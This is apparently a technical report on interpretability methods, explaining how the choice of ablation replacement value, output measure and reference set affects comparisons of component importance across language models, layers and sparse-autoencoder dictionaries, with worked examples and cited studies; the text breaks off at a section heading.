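# Comparing the Effects of Ablations Across Models, Layers and Feature Dictionaries

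## What an ablation effect measures and what a comparison claims

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher switches off one part while the network runs, leaves everything else alone, and compares the output with that of the intact network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining neural networks, likens the method to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists assume that a brain region is involved in a behaviour if damage to the region takes the behaviour away. Researchers use the size of the change in output to measure how much the part matters. They rank the parts of one model by this measure and also compare it across layers and models.

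Take an invented case. A company trains one language model further on legal documents and, separately, on medical notes. The two resulting models are *fine-tunes* of the original; call them A and B. In each, a researcher switches off the same attention head, a small unit that moves information between words. The error in predicting the next word rises by 0.8 in A and by 0.4 in B. It is tempting to conclude that A depends on the head twice as much, but the same numbers could have come about in other ways:

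- A was less sure of the right word to begin with, and the error measure moves further for an unsure model under the same push.
- The value that the researcher put in place of the head's output was ordinary for B and strange for A, so part of the 0.8 is confusion.
- B has another head that makes up some of the loss.
- Legal training made the head's output larger in A. Removing it is then a bigger jolt, and any jolt of that size at that point might have done the damage.
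- The researcher tested A on legal prompts and B on medical ones.
- There were forty prompts per model and the gap is noise.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. The model computes the logits from the input tokens in successive stages called layers. Training fixes the model's weights, but its activations, the numbers it computes from a particular input, change with the input.

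At each token, the model carries a vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. Part of each layer's output comes from its attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) explains that the heads of a layer work in parallel. Each head mixes information from the tokens it attends to, and the layer then joins the results and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection. A researcher can therefore remove one head and leave the layer's other heads running.

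Researchers also ablate directions and latents, which are not built into the architecture. A direction is a vector in activation space, and ablating it removes the part of the activation that lies along it. In this report, a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction, together with its activation, is a latent. Later components sometimes offset part of an ablation's effect, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls self-repair.

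### The formula and its specification

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of an ablation as a gap in performance:

ablation effect = P(ablated model) − P(intact model)

P is the output measure, averaged over a set of inputs. The component can be a neuron, a direction, a head or a whole layer. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) applies causal mediation analysis to neural networks. In that framework, the same before-and-after difference is called the indirect effect.

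The sign of the effect depends on P. A harmful ablation gives a positive number if P is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It gives a negative number if P is accuracy, though some papers reverse the subtraction so that harm comes out positive. Papers also measure loss against different targets. Li and Janson score the ablated model against the intact model's predictions, and they note that many others score it against the correct labels. Removing a head that pushes a model towards wrong answers would raise the loss against the intact model's predictions and lower the loss against the labels.

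Readers can interpret an ablation effect only if they know the model, the component, the replacement value (zero, an average, a value from another input or a fitted constant), the layers and token positions covered, the output measure and the input set. If any of these differ between two measurements, that alone may explain why the effects differ.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. They then tested a circuit in the small language model GPT-2, a set of heads that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for picking the right name at the end of a sentence about two people. They ablated everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. The original study had found 87%. That study had spared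 the token positions named in the circuit, and ablating at every position lowered the score. It had also ablated whole components, and ablating single connections between components instead raised the score. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below zero. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging before calculating the percentage.

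The choice of inputs also limits what an ablation can show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching results don't support claims about behaviour on other prompts. Their example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing its activations with those from a sentence about the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while using activations from an Italian translation locates the components that deal with the language.

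The code may also ablate something other than what the specification names. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that was supposed to zero one head of GPT-2 small but applied the zeroing after the output projection. The projection mixes all the heads together, so the program deleted part of every head's output. Huang moved the intervention to just before the projection and ran both versions on all 144 heads, with the same model and inputs. The two sets of effects were almost unrelated (correlation 0.057), and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares general-purpose models with specialist ones, clearly specifies where it intervenes. A switch multiplies each head's contribution by 0 or 1 before it enters the residual stream,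 at every token position, so all later layers lose an ablated head's contribution too.

### Dependence and the effect of one intervention

The researcher wants to know how far the model's behaviour depends on the component. An ablation effect is evidence about this from a single intervention, and it can overstate or understate the dependence.

An ablation effect can understate how much a component contributes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either rock is removed, the bottle still breaks, so each removal has an effect of zero even though the rocks broke the bottle. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet shown this exact pattern in a large language model, where the contributions of several components usually add up and removing any one of them has some effect.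 But many studies keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, so they can miss a component that contributes but has a small effect when removed.

The measured effect can also be too large, because an ablation disturbs the network as well as removing information. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) measured how much of the damage comes from disturbance alone in image classifiers. They replaced each block's output with its mean, then compared the damage with that from a shuffled version of the same change, which had the same length and was applied at the same place but was unrelated to what the block computed. In MambaVision-T, which mixes attention with another kind of layer, the shuffled change did nearly the same damage. Averaged over blocks, the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.044 to +0.016 percentage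 points of accuracy. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change. A drop in accuracy can therefore reflect lost information in one network and sensitivity to disturbance at that location in another.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, interpret a successful ablation of a circuit as "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation", which does not show that the behaviour is located there and nowhere else. Inferring that the behaviour depends on the circuit requires further assumptions, for instance that no other component compensates. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. They report the same for another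 thirty, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which are poor evidence of what sections a paper contains. The ten papers were hand-picked, so we can't tell from either count how common the omission is in the field.

### Four strengths of claim

Papers that report ablation effects make claims of quite different strength:

1. The head has some effect on the behaviour.
2. The head matters more than another head in the same model.
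3. The head matters more in model A than in model B.
4. The head matters *k* times as much in A as in B.

**Some effect.** The effect must be distinguishable from sampling noise, and the output measure must be able to change. GPT-2 small got 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could have lowered its accuracy there. The claim also needs a matched random control, the same ablation applied to randomly chosen heads, because removing almost anything may do some harm. Huang picked five heads using half of the examples of a word-copying task and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average. The mean was 0.029 across 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers. No random set reached 0.412. This is strong evidence of an effect, but not of one specific to copying.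 When Huang subtracted the five heads' effect on arithmetic, their advantage over random heads shrank to a doubtful level, and a larger rerun weakened it further.

A claim that an ablation has *no* effect needs as much care as a claim that it has one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines a direction tied to models giving up correct answers. Ablating it changed the behaviour of Qwen-7B but not that of some other models. The paper treats one of these null results as a real absence of effect because its interval is narrow enough to rule out an effect as large as Qwen-7B's. A wide interval around zero would have shown only that the experiment was too small to rule out such an effect.

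When two heads in the same model are compared, both ablations start from the same intact model, so P(intact model) cancels and only the two ablated scores remain. On any single prompt, loss and the probability of the right token must then rank the heads in the same order, because one always falls as the other rises. Averages over many prompts can rank them differently. The rest of the specification has to be the same for both heads, and the order should hold on fresh data. Huang's ranking did, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. The order should also hold when the replacement value changes. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, mean ablation lowered the score from about 60 to about 50 both for a set of "reasoning" heads and for a set of ordinary heads. The main experiments use zero ablation, and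 the paper interprets the results only as sensitivity to complete removal.

**More in A than in B.** Here the two effects have different baselines, which don't cancel. The claim is about a difference between two differences, and the researcher has to test that quantity directly. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes the usual error of finding a significant effect in one group but not in the other and concluding that the groups differ. In a made-up example from the teaching article *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, one drug improves the performance of mice by 25 seconds and another by 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 15 seconds with a standard error of about 14, which is weak evidence that the first drug is better.

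Even if the statistics are sound, the answer can still depend on the output measure. In the invented case, suppose the ablation lowers the correct token's logit by exactly 1 in both fine-tunes and leaves all other logits unchanged, and that all prompts behave alike. The numbers are then as follows.

| | Fine-tune A | Fine-tune B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right token, intact | 28.7% | 71.4% |
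| Probability of the right token, ablated | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Rise in loss | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fall in logit | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in probability | 15.8 points | 23.5 points |

The head matters more in A when measured by loss, equally in both when measured by logit, and more in B when measured by probability. Psychologists know this problem well. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, describe a memory experiment in which recall falls by 0.30 in one group and 0.16 in another, while the underlying strength of memory may have fallen by the same amount in both. Whether it did depends on how strength turns into recall, which nobody has measured.

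Some comparisons do not depend on the choice of scale. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, stretching or squeezing the scale can remove a difference between effects unless the lines on the graph cross. For ablations, this means that if A starts at least as high as B and ends lower than B, A lost more on every scale that keeps the order of scores, because the range A fell through includes the range B fell through. In the table, A starts lower and ends lower, so this rule does not apply and the claim needs a reason for preferring one measure.

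Kousar and Zia had the same difficulty with real models. In absolute terms, the content of a block mattered far less in MambaVision than in Swin-T, another attention-only classifier, but removing a MambaVision block did little damage of any kind. The share of the damage due to content was about the same in the two networks when measured by accuracy, and lower in MambaVision when measured by the rank of the correct class.

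**A claim of "*k* times as much"** requires a ratio scale, on which zero means none of the attribute and ratios stay the same whatever the unit. Length is measured on such a scale, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. A rise in loss also has a true zero, so "the loss rose twice as much in A" is a sound statement about loss. "A depends on the head twice as much" also needs an argument that dependence grows in proportion to the rise in loss, at the same rate in both models. In the table, the ratio of A to B is 2 by loss, 1 by logit and about 0.67 by probability.

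Expressing effects as percentages does not make them comparable unless the baselines match. In Qwen-7B, ablating the capitulation direction cut the rate at which the model switched away from a correct answer by 4.8 percentage points, or about 27% of the original rate. In a model that switched 40% of the time, the same 4.8-point cut would be 12% of the original rate, so the relative effect in Qwen-7B would be more than twice as large.

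## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resample, counterfactual or optimal

To ablate a component, researchers replace its activation with another value, usually one of the five kinds in the table. The choice can make the measured effect several times larger or smaller. In the table, A(x) is the component's activation on input x, X′ is another input drawn at random from the same set, and E is the average over that set. M(X) is the intact model's output, M(X, a) is its output with the component held at the value a, and L is the loss between these two outputs.

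| Method | Replacement for A(x) | Question | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? | None |
| Mean | E[A(X′)] | What happens if the component gives its average output whatever the input? | One pass over a reference set |
| Resample | A(X′) | What happens if the component responds to some other input? | A second run per input, and repeats to reduce noise |
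| Counterfactual | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with only the studied information changed | What does this piece of information contribute through the component? | A second run per input, and usually hand-built prompt pairs |
| Optimal | a*, the constant a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the rest of the model do without the component's information? | A round of training per component |

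**Zero.** Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so zeroing a head has the same result as deleting it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses this fact to shrink GPT-2 small, and points out that mean ablation replaces the head with a fixed vector. Zero works badly when the component's output is never near zero. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) warns that an unusual zero can act as a "strong idiosyncratic signal" to later components. The paper describes a search for connections to cut inside GPT-2 to make its text less toxic. The search cut 12 of 11,611 connections when it replaced them with zero and 84 when it used means, for a similar result, though one training setting also differed between the runs.

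**Mean.** Li and colleagues argue that if a later component doesn't receive the true value, the mean is the most general estimate of it. But a neuron may never output its mean. For example, a neuron that outputs +5 and −5 equally often has a mean of zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found neurons in the language model RoBERTa whose activations have two peaks like this. Their paper, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposes *peak ablation* instead, which sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin.

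To test it, they ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in four models, in steps of 10%. With half the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B still predicted 51.3% of next tokens correctly under peak ablation, 49.7% under mean and 48.0% under zero, compared with 60.1% when intact. In an image classifier the three methods hardly differed. In RoBERTa with 90% of neurons ablated, the order was reversed, with 11.2% for zero, 10.5% for mean and 6.4% for peak. So the constant that does the least damage in one model can do the most in another. Resampling usually did more damage than any of the constants, but they took the replacement activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, which is harsher than using another input from the same dataset.

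**Resample ablation** replaces a component's activation with one it produced on a different input, so the damage depends on how similar the two inputs are. Li and Janson compared two tasks. In one, every prompt follows the same template ("The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18"), and resampling did relatively little harm. In the other, sentence structure varies, so an activation computed at a name can replace one computed at a verb, and resampling did much more harm. This difference comes from the prompts and shouldn't be interpreted as a difference in how much the model depends on the component.

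**Counterfactual ablation** is popular because it changes only the studied information, which keeps such clashes rare. However, it can't be used for many questions. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" moves every later word by one position, so the two prompts no longer line up. Li and Janson also class it as a *partial* ablation, because the replacement still depends on the input and may leave useful information in place. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are *total* ablations, whose replacements carry no information about the input.

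The **optimal** value is a constant fitted by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Li and Janson concede that this constant might activate mechanisms that the intact model did not use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from misleading information in the replacement value. The value may carry information about a different input x′, so that the model treats the actual input x as if it were x′. It may instead conflict with what the other components carry, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

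Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the best it can do is give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the other input's activation, the classifier gives the wrong label 100% and the loss is infinite. The true activation is missing in both cases, so the loss above 0.69 comes from spoofing, in which the inserted activation misleads the classifier about its input.

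All total ablations delete the same information, so Li and Janson reason that the one with the lowest loss contains the least spoofing. They prove that this is optimal ablation:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component is held at the constant a. Optimal ablation uses the a* that makes g smallest, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.
2. Take any other total ablation and call its replacement R. Under zero or mean ablation R is always the same value, and under resampling it varies.
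3. R is independent of the input. The inputs that happen to receive R = a are therefore an ordinary sample of all inputs, and their average loss is g(a).
4. The method's overall loss is then the average of g(R). None of the values in that average is below g(a*), so the average isn't either.
5. Subtracting the intact model's loss, which is the same for every method, gives the result for the loss gap.

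The replacement in counterfactual ablation depends on the input, so step 3 fails and the proof doesn't rule out a counterfactual gap below the optimal one. The proof also covers only the loss that the constant was fitted to minimise, so an optimal constant for loss could do worse than the mean on accuracy. The smallest gap can still contain some spoofing. Li and Janson note that a component that always carries strong, exact information may have no neutral replacement value.

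### A linear example

The effect on a comparison is easiest to see in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Let the output be the activation a plus terms from the rest of the model, and let the loss be the squared difference from the intact output. Replacing a by r then costs (a − r)². If a has mean μ and variance σ² over the inputs, the average costs are:

- zero: E[a²] = σ² + μ²
- mean: E[(a − μ)²] = σ²
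- resample: E[(a − a′)²] = 2σ², since two independent draws each contribute one variance

The mean is also the optimal constant here, as Li and Janson show for any model that is linear in the activation and scored by squared error. The activation could have variance 1 in two models, but a mean of 5 in one and 0 in the other.

| Replacement | Loss, model with mean 5 | Loss, model with mean 0 |
|---|---|---|
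| Zero | 26 | 1 |
| Mean (also optimal) | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 2 | 2 |

The first model depends on the component 26 times as much as the second when measured by zero ablation, but equally when measured by mean ablation. The component varies with the input equally in both models, and the difference under zero ablation comes from a constant offset that carries no information about the input. An engineer who plans to delete the component should count the offset's effect, because deletion removes the offset too, but a researcher who wants to know how the model uses its input should exclude it.

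Resampling doubles both losses to twice the variance, so the ratio between the two models is still correct. This depends on the models being linear. A counterfactual replacement with the same mean and variance would give a loss of 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the paired activations. At ρ = 0.9 the loss is only 0.2σ², because the replacement is close to the original activation.

*Thinking Sparks!* splits the output of real attention heads in the same way, into an average over prompts and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. This difference matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical agreement, once with zeros and once with means. The correlation between the two sets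 of accuracy drops was 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were close to zero in the five models with high correlations, but often not in GPT-2. If a researcher compares GPT-2 with Llama by zero ablation, the GPT-2 results therefore include the effect of removing nonzero averages, while the Llama results mostly do not.

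Training can create a similar mismatch. Dropout sets random parts of a network to zero at each training step. Li and Janson point out that a network trained this way learns to treat zero as "no information", so zero ablation causes little spoofing. Dropout also leads the network to spread its computation over many components, which reduces the effect of removing any one of them. A smaller zero-ablation effect in a dropout-trained model could therefore come from either reduced spoofing or more distributed computation.

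### How far the methods disagreed in GPT-2

In 2024 Li and Janson measured these differences in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the name-picking task that Miller and colleagues also studied. They ablated the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, which process each token separately, one component at a time. They made the counterfactual prompts by replacing the names with other random names.

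| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal gap as a share of this method's gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

The percentages compare each method with optimal ablation and can't be used to compare the other methods with one another, because the median component may differ between columns. Measured by average gap, zero ablation does only about 1.4 times the damage of mean ablation, whereas dividing 33.0 by 11.1 would suggest three times.

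For the median component, the counterfactual gap is only slightly larger than the optimal gap, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must therefore have very large counterfactual gaps. These are probably the heads that carry information about the names, since a swapped-in name pushes the model towards predicting a person who isn't in the sentence.

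Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods, so they count the 0.907 agreement with it in favour of optimal ablation. But they also argue that optimal ablation is the better measure of the two, and close agreement with a measure they consider flawed is only moderate support. The 0.590 for zero ablation is more useful to someone choosing a method, because a figure that low means the ranking of components changes a good deal, as well as the sizes of their effects.

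The replacement value also affected how good the known circuit for this task looked. Earlier researchers had found that circuit by hand, and it looked close to the best possible under optimal ablation but poor under the other methods. Li and Janson searched automatically for better circuits. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the hand-found circuit's. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found one had losses 84–85% lower.

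Li and Janson found a similar change in the larger GPT-2-XL, this time between layers. A standard way to locate stored facts is to corrupt the words that name the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restore one group of layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability returns. When the words were corrupted with random noise, as in the original method, restoring the best group of five attention layers at the last token recovered 20.2% of the probability, while groups centred on the middle layers (15–23) recovered 7.0% on average. When they were replaced with an optimal constant instead, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%. The best group's effect therefore rose from about 3 times the middle layers' average to about 25 times.

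García-Carrasco and colleagues found that they could prune less of a model with zero ablation than with mean ablation. They went through GPT-2 small from the last layer to the first and removed each component whose ablation changed the output by less than a set threshold. On an acronym-completion task, mean ablation produced a model that was 33% smaller and got every test example right, with only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks remaining. With zero ablation, accuracy collapsed not far beyond a 20% reduction, and repeated runs gave different results. Their explanation is that zeroing a head is more likely to disrupt later components, so more heads exceed the threshold and are kept as important.

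### A one-head circuit that dissolved

In May 2026 an independent researcher tried to find the attention head that drives a latent in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The researcher trained a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on the residual stream after layer 12. The test prompts contained a pair of tokens A B, a short gap, then A again, so the model should continue with B, a kind of copying called induction. The researcher picked the latent whose activation rose most on these prompts compared with matched controls, then ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time.

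| Head in layer 12 | Change in latent, zero ablation | Change in latent, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation alone suggested a clean circuit in which head 3 (L12H3) drives the induction latent. The confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 did not overlap, and the researcher had drafted half a write-up before seeing the mean-ablation results. Under mean ablation, ablating any of the heads failed to reduce the latent's activation, so the results no longer supported the circuit.

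The researcher argued that heads never output exactly zero in training, so zeroing one produces activations unlike those the network was trained on. That may be right, but only the rest of layer 12 lies between the head and the latent, so there is little later computation to disrupt. The linear example offers a simpler explanation. If head 3 adds a roughly constant amount along the latent's direction, zeroing it removes that amount and the latent falls, even though the head carries no information about the particular prompt.

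Mean ablation could also have missed a real contribution, because the researcher averaged the head's output over the induction prompts. If head 3 marks a repeated token on all of them, some of that signal remains in the average and keeps the latent's activation up. Averaging over the control prompts would have tested this better. Another head may also have compensated for the ablation. The case is strong evidence against inferring a circuit from zero ablation alone, but weaker evidence that head 3 doesn't contribute to the latent.

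Some results did hold under both zero and mean ablation. Ablating head 6 reduced the activation of a different latent, which responds to repeated phrasing, by about 30% with either method. The experiment covers one layer of one model, with one dictionary size and artificial prompts, and does not include resample ablation.

### Findings that survive a change of method

Other studies changed the replacement value and found much the same thing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Zeroing them lowered the score by 40.6 points and mean-ablating them lowered it by 36.3, with a spread of about 6 points in each case. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. When an effect is this much larger than its control, the replacement value is unlikely to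 matter much. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first layer's MLP block ranked first among 24 groups of components for recalling facts in GPT-2 small, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the value from a paired prompt.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages a model's weights instead of its activations. Replacing the damaged weights with the average of the whole matrix, which is tiny, changed the size of the disturbance by a typical factor of only 1.02 compared with replacing them with zero. Column averages, which lie further from zero, changed it by a factor of about 1.5. This hints that mean and zero replacement agree more closely when the mean is near zero.

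Li and Subramani (2026) ran the most thorough check in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* They extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole heads and MLP blocks and then from single neurons inside the MLP blocks. With zero ablation, removing a task's whole-component circuit hurt other tasks about as much as its own, while removing a neuron circuit mostly hurt its own task. They then reran the main experiments with mean ablation, averaging activations at each token position over altered versions of the task's prompts, in which a small change makes a different answer correct.

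Both conclusions held. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for whole components and at 0.86 or 0.80 for neurons, depending on how the neurons were selected. The *specificity gap*, the extra accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated instead of another task's, stayed near zero for whole components (0.7 points with zeros and 1.6 with means) and large for neurons (29.4 and 36.1).

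This is good evidence for claims about what the circuits have in common across these models, but weaker evidence that one model has *k* times the effect of another. The figures below are for the neuron circuits in three of the five models.

| Model | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.9 points | 32.2 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26.0 points | 34.2 points |
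| Qwen3-4B | 43.5 points | 44.1 points |

The models rank in the same order under both methods, but Qwen's gap is 2.2 times Llama's with zeros and 1.4 times with means, because switching methods changed Llama's gap by 12 points and Qwen's by less than one. A high correlation between the methods wouldn't reveal this, since it can stay near 1 even if one method produces drops twice as large as the other's. Researchers comparing models should publish each model's effects under each method.

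### Does the question settle the method?

Researchers often justify a replacement value by the question they were asking, as *Thinking Sparks!* does when it uses zero ablation to study complete removal. This is fair, and for pruning it's decisive, since the engineer will use the zeroed model. Someone who wants to know which heads carry a person's name needs counterfactual prompts that change the name, and neither method would be much use for the other purpose.

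The defence is weaker when the question is how far the model relies on what the component computes from its input, as it is in most comparisons. Mean, resample and optimal ablation all fit that question, and their average gaps in GPT-2 were 0.0405, 0.0559 and 0.0035. Li and Janson get a unique answer by asking for the *best* performance possible without the component, which adds a condition to the question. Their method fits a constant that the intact model may never produce, then counts the model's performance with that constant as its performance without the component. Someone who wants to know how the model copes with an ordinary wrong value could reasonably prefer resampling.

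So the research question narrows the choice of method but doesn't settle it, and the same method can still make a different change to each model. In the linear example, turning the head off completely removes an offset of 5 from one model and nothing from the other. For comparing how two models use their inputs, mean or optimal ablation is the safer main measure, with resampling as a check because its replacements are at least real activations. If the methods rank the two models differently, the researcher can still make a claim about removal or about variation, but not about dependence in general.

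### Which reference set to use for two models

A mean depends on the inputs used to compute it, and comparing two models also requires choosing whose activations to average. The general rule is to run both models on the same reference prompts and ablate each with its own mean. Using the original model's mean in a fine-tune has the same problem as using zero. In the linear example, putting a mean of 5 into a model whose own mean is 0 gives an ablation effect of 26 instead of 1, and the extra 25 comes from the shift in the mean during fine-tuning.

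Choosing the prompts takes more thought when the models have different specialities, like the legal and medical fine-tunes in the invented case. Suppose that in both models the activation averages 5 on legal text and 0 on medical text, with variance 1 on each kind. If each test replaces the activation with the mean for its own kind of text, the mean squared change in the activation is 1. If the reference set is an even mixture, the mean is 2.5 and the mean squared change rises to 1 + 2.5² = 7.25 on either kind of text. Using the mixed mean also removes the component's information about which kind of text is in the prompt. Either choice is defensible, but it must be the same for both models, and the test prompts should match too.

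*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training data, replaces each head's output with its average on the source language. This suits a study of transfer between languages, but an effect measured in a new language then includes any difference between the head's average outputs in the two languages. The results varied more in repeat tests that used zeros instead.

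A narrow reference set has a different weakness, which is that the mean preserves whatever the component does on every prompt in the set. This may have happened with L12H3. If a head signals that a name comes next and every prompt ends just before a name, mean ablation will leave the signal in place and the head will seem to have little effect. Optimal ablation has the same problem when the researcher fits the constant on those prompts. The remedy is to include prompts where the signal should be absent, in the same proportion for both models.

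Means computed separately for each token position can also leak information. Li and Janson computed such means over 20,000 prompts of varying length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the "mean" would have been that prompt's own activation, so they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. When they zeroed a component, they left the padding token at the start unchanged because it is the same for every input and attention heads sometimes attend to it by default.

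Optimal constants should be fitted on prompts kept separate from the test prompts, and trained equally well in both models. If training stops early in one model, its constant won't yet be optimal, and the remaining spoofing will make that model look more dependent on the ablated component.

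## Checking whether the ablated model is in a state it never normally reaches

An ablation can put a model in a state it never reaches on ordinary inputs. Part of the measured effect may then come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the component's information. This matters most in comparisons, because the same procedure can leave one model in a normal state and push another far outside its usual range.

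An ablation can leave the normal range in three ways:

- The component never produces the replacement value. Zero is such a value for a head whose output is always large.
- The component does produce the value, but never together with what the other components are carrying.
- The replacement changes the length of the residual stream vector, and the next normalisation step then rescales everything else in the vector.

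Mean and resample ablation mostly avoid unusual values, but both can create combinations of values that never normally occur. These combinations are one source of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

### Ordinary values that clash

Suppose two neurons both output +5 on one kind of input and −5 on the other, so later layers only receive the pairs (5, 5) and (−5, −5). Resampling the second neuron can produce (5, −5), and mean ablation produces (5, 0). Later layers have never received either pair, even though −5 is a normal value for the second neuron.

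*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping values between inputs will nearly always produce a state the model never normally reaches eventually. In the simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both on the disc's edge, gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every such swap. In a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range regardless of the others, which is unlikely for components that all respond to the same text. Replacing a coordinate with its mean keeps the point inside a disc, but can move it outside a narrow slanted ellipse, the shape that correlated components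 produce.

A clash can give a large ablation effect to a component that plays no part in the decision. Grant and colleagues describe a classifier that decides by the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On ordinary inputs h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel and only h₃ and h₄ affect y. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the input (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Replacing the first input's h₂ with the second's gives y = 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, which flips the decision. Mean ablation holds h₂ at 2 and gives y = 0 on both inputs, so the classifier can no longer distinguish them. The network needs h₂ to cancel h₁, but it would be wrong to conclude from these effects that h₂ makes the decision. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models.

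Clashes also affect the latents of a dictionary, which are zero on most tokens. Simple resampling can switch a latent on at a token where it would normally be off. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared this with a version that leaves zeros alone and exchanges only positive activations. The paper ranked the latents of two GPT-2 dictionaries and counted how many of the top 50 were shared between them. For the standard dictionary, 4% were shared under simple resampling and 83% when zeros stayed at zero. For the other dictionary, the share rose only from 77.5% to 85%. The conclusion of a comparison between the two dictionaries would therefore depend on whether the resampling left zeros alone.

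### Changes in vector length

A transformer normalises the residual stream to a standard size before each block uses it, and again before computing the logits. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) explains that removing one component of the stream makes the total smaller, so normalisation amplifies all the others.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that zero ablation changes the length of the residual stream more than other ablations do, and that zeroing one head in the last layer can shorten it by about 5%. Every other contribution then grows by a factor of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Suppose the head supplies 0.3 of a logit difference of 4. Without it, the remaining 3.7 grows to about 3.9, so the measured effect is 0.1 instead of 0.3. This error varies between heads. In GPT-2 small, zeroing one last-layer head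 changed the scaling much more than other ablations did, while for another head all the methods gave similar results.

### When an abnormal state does harm

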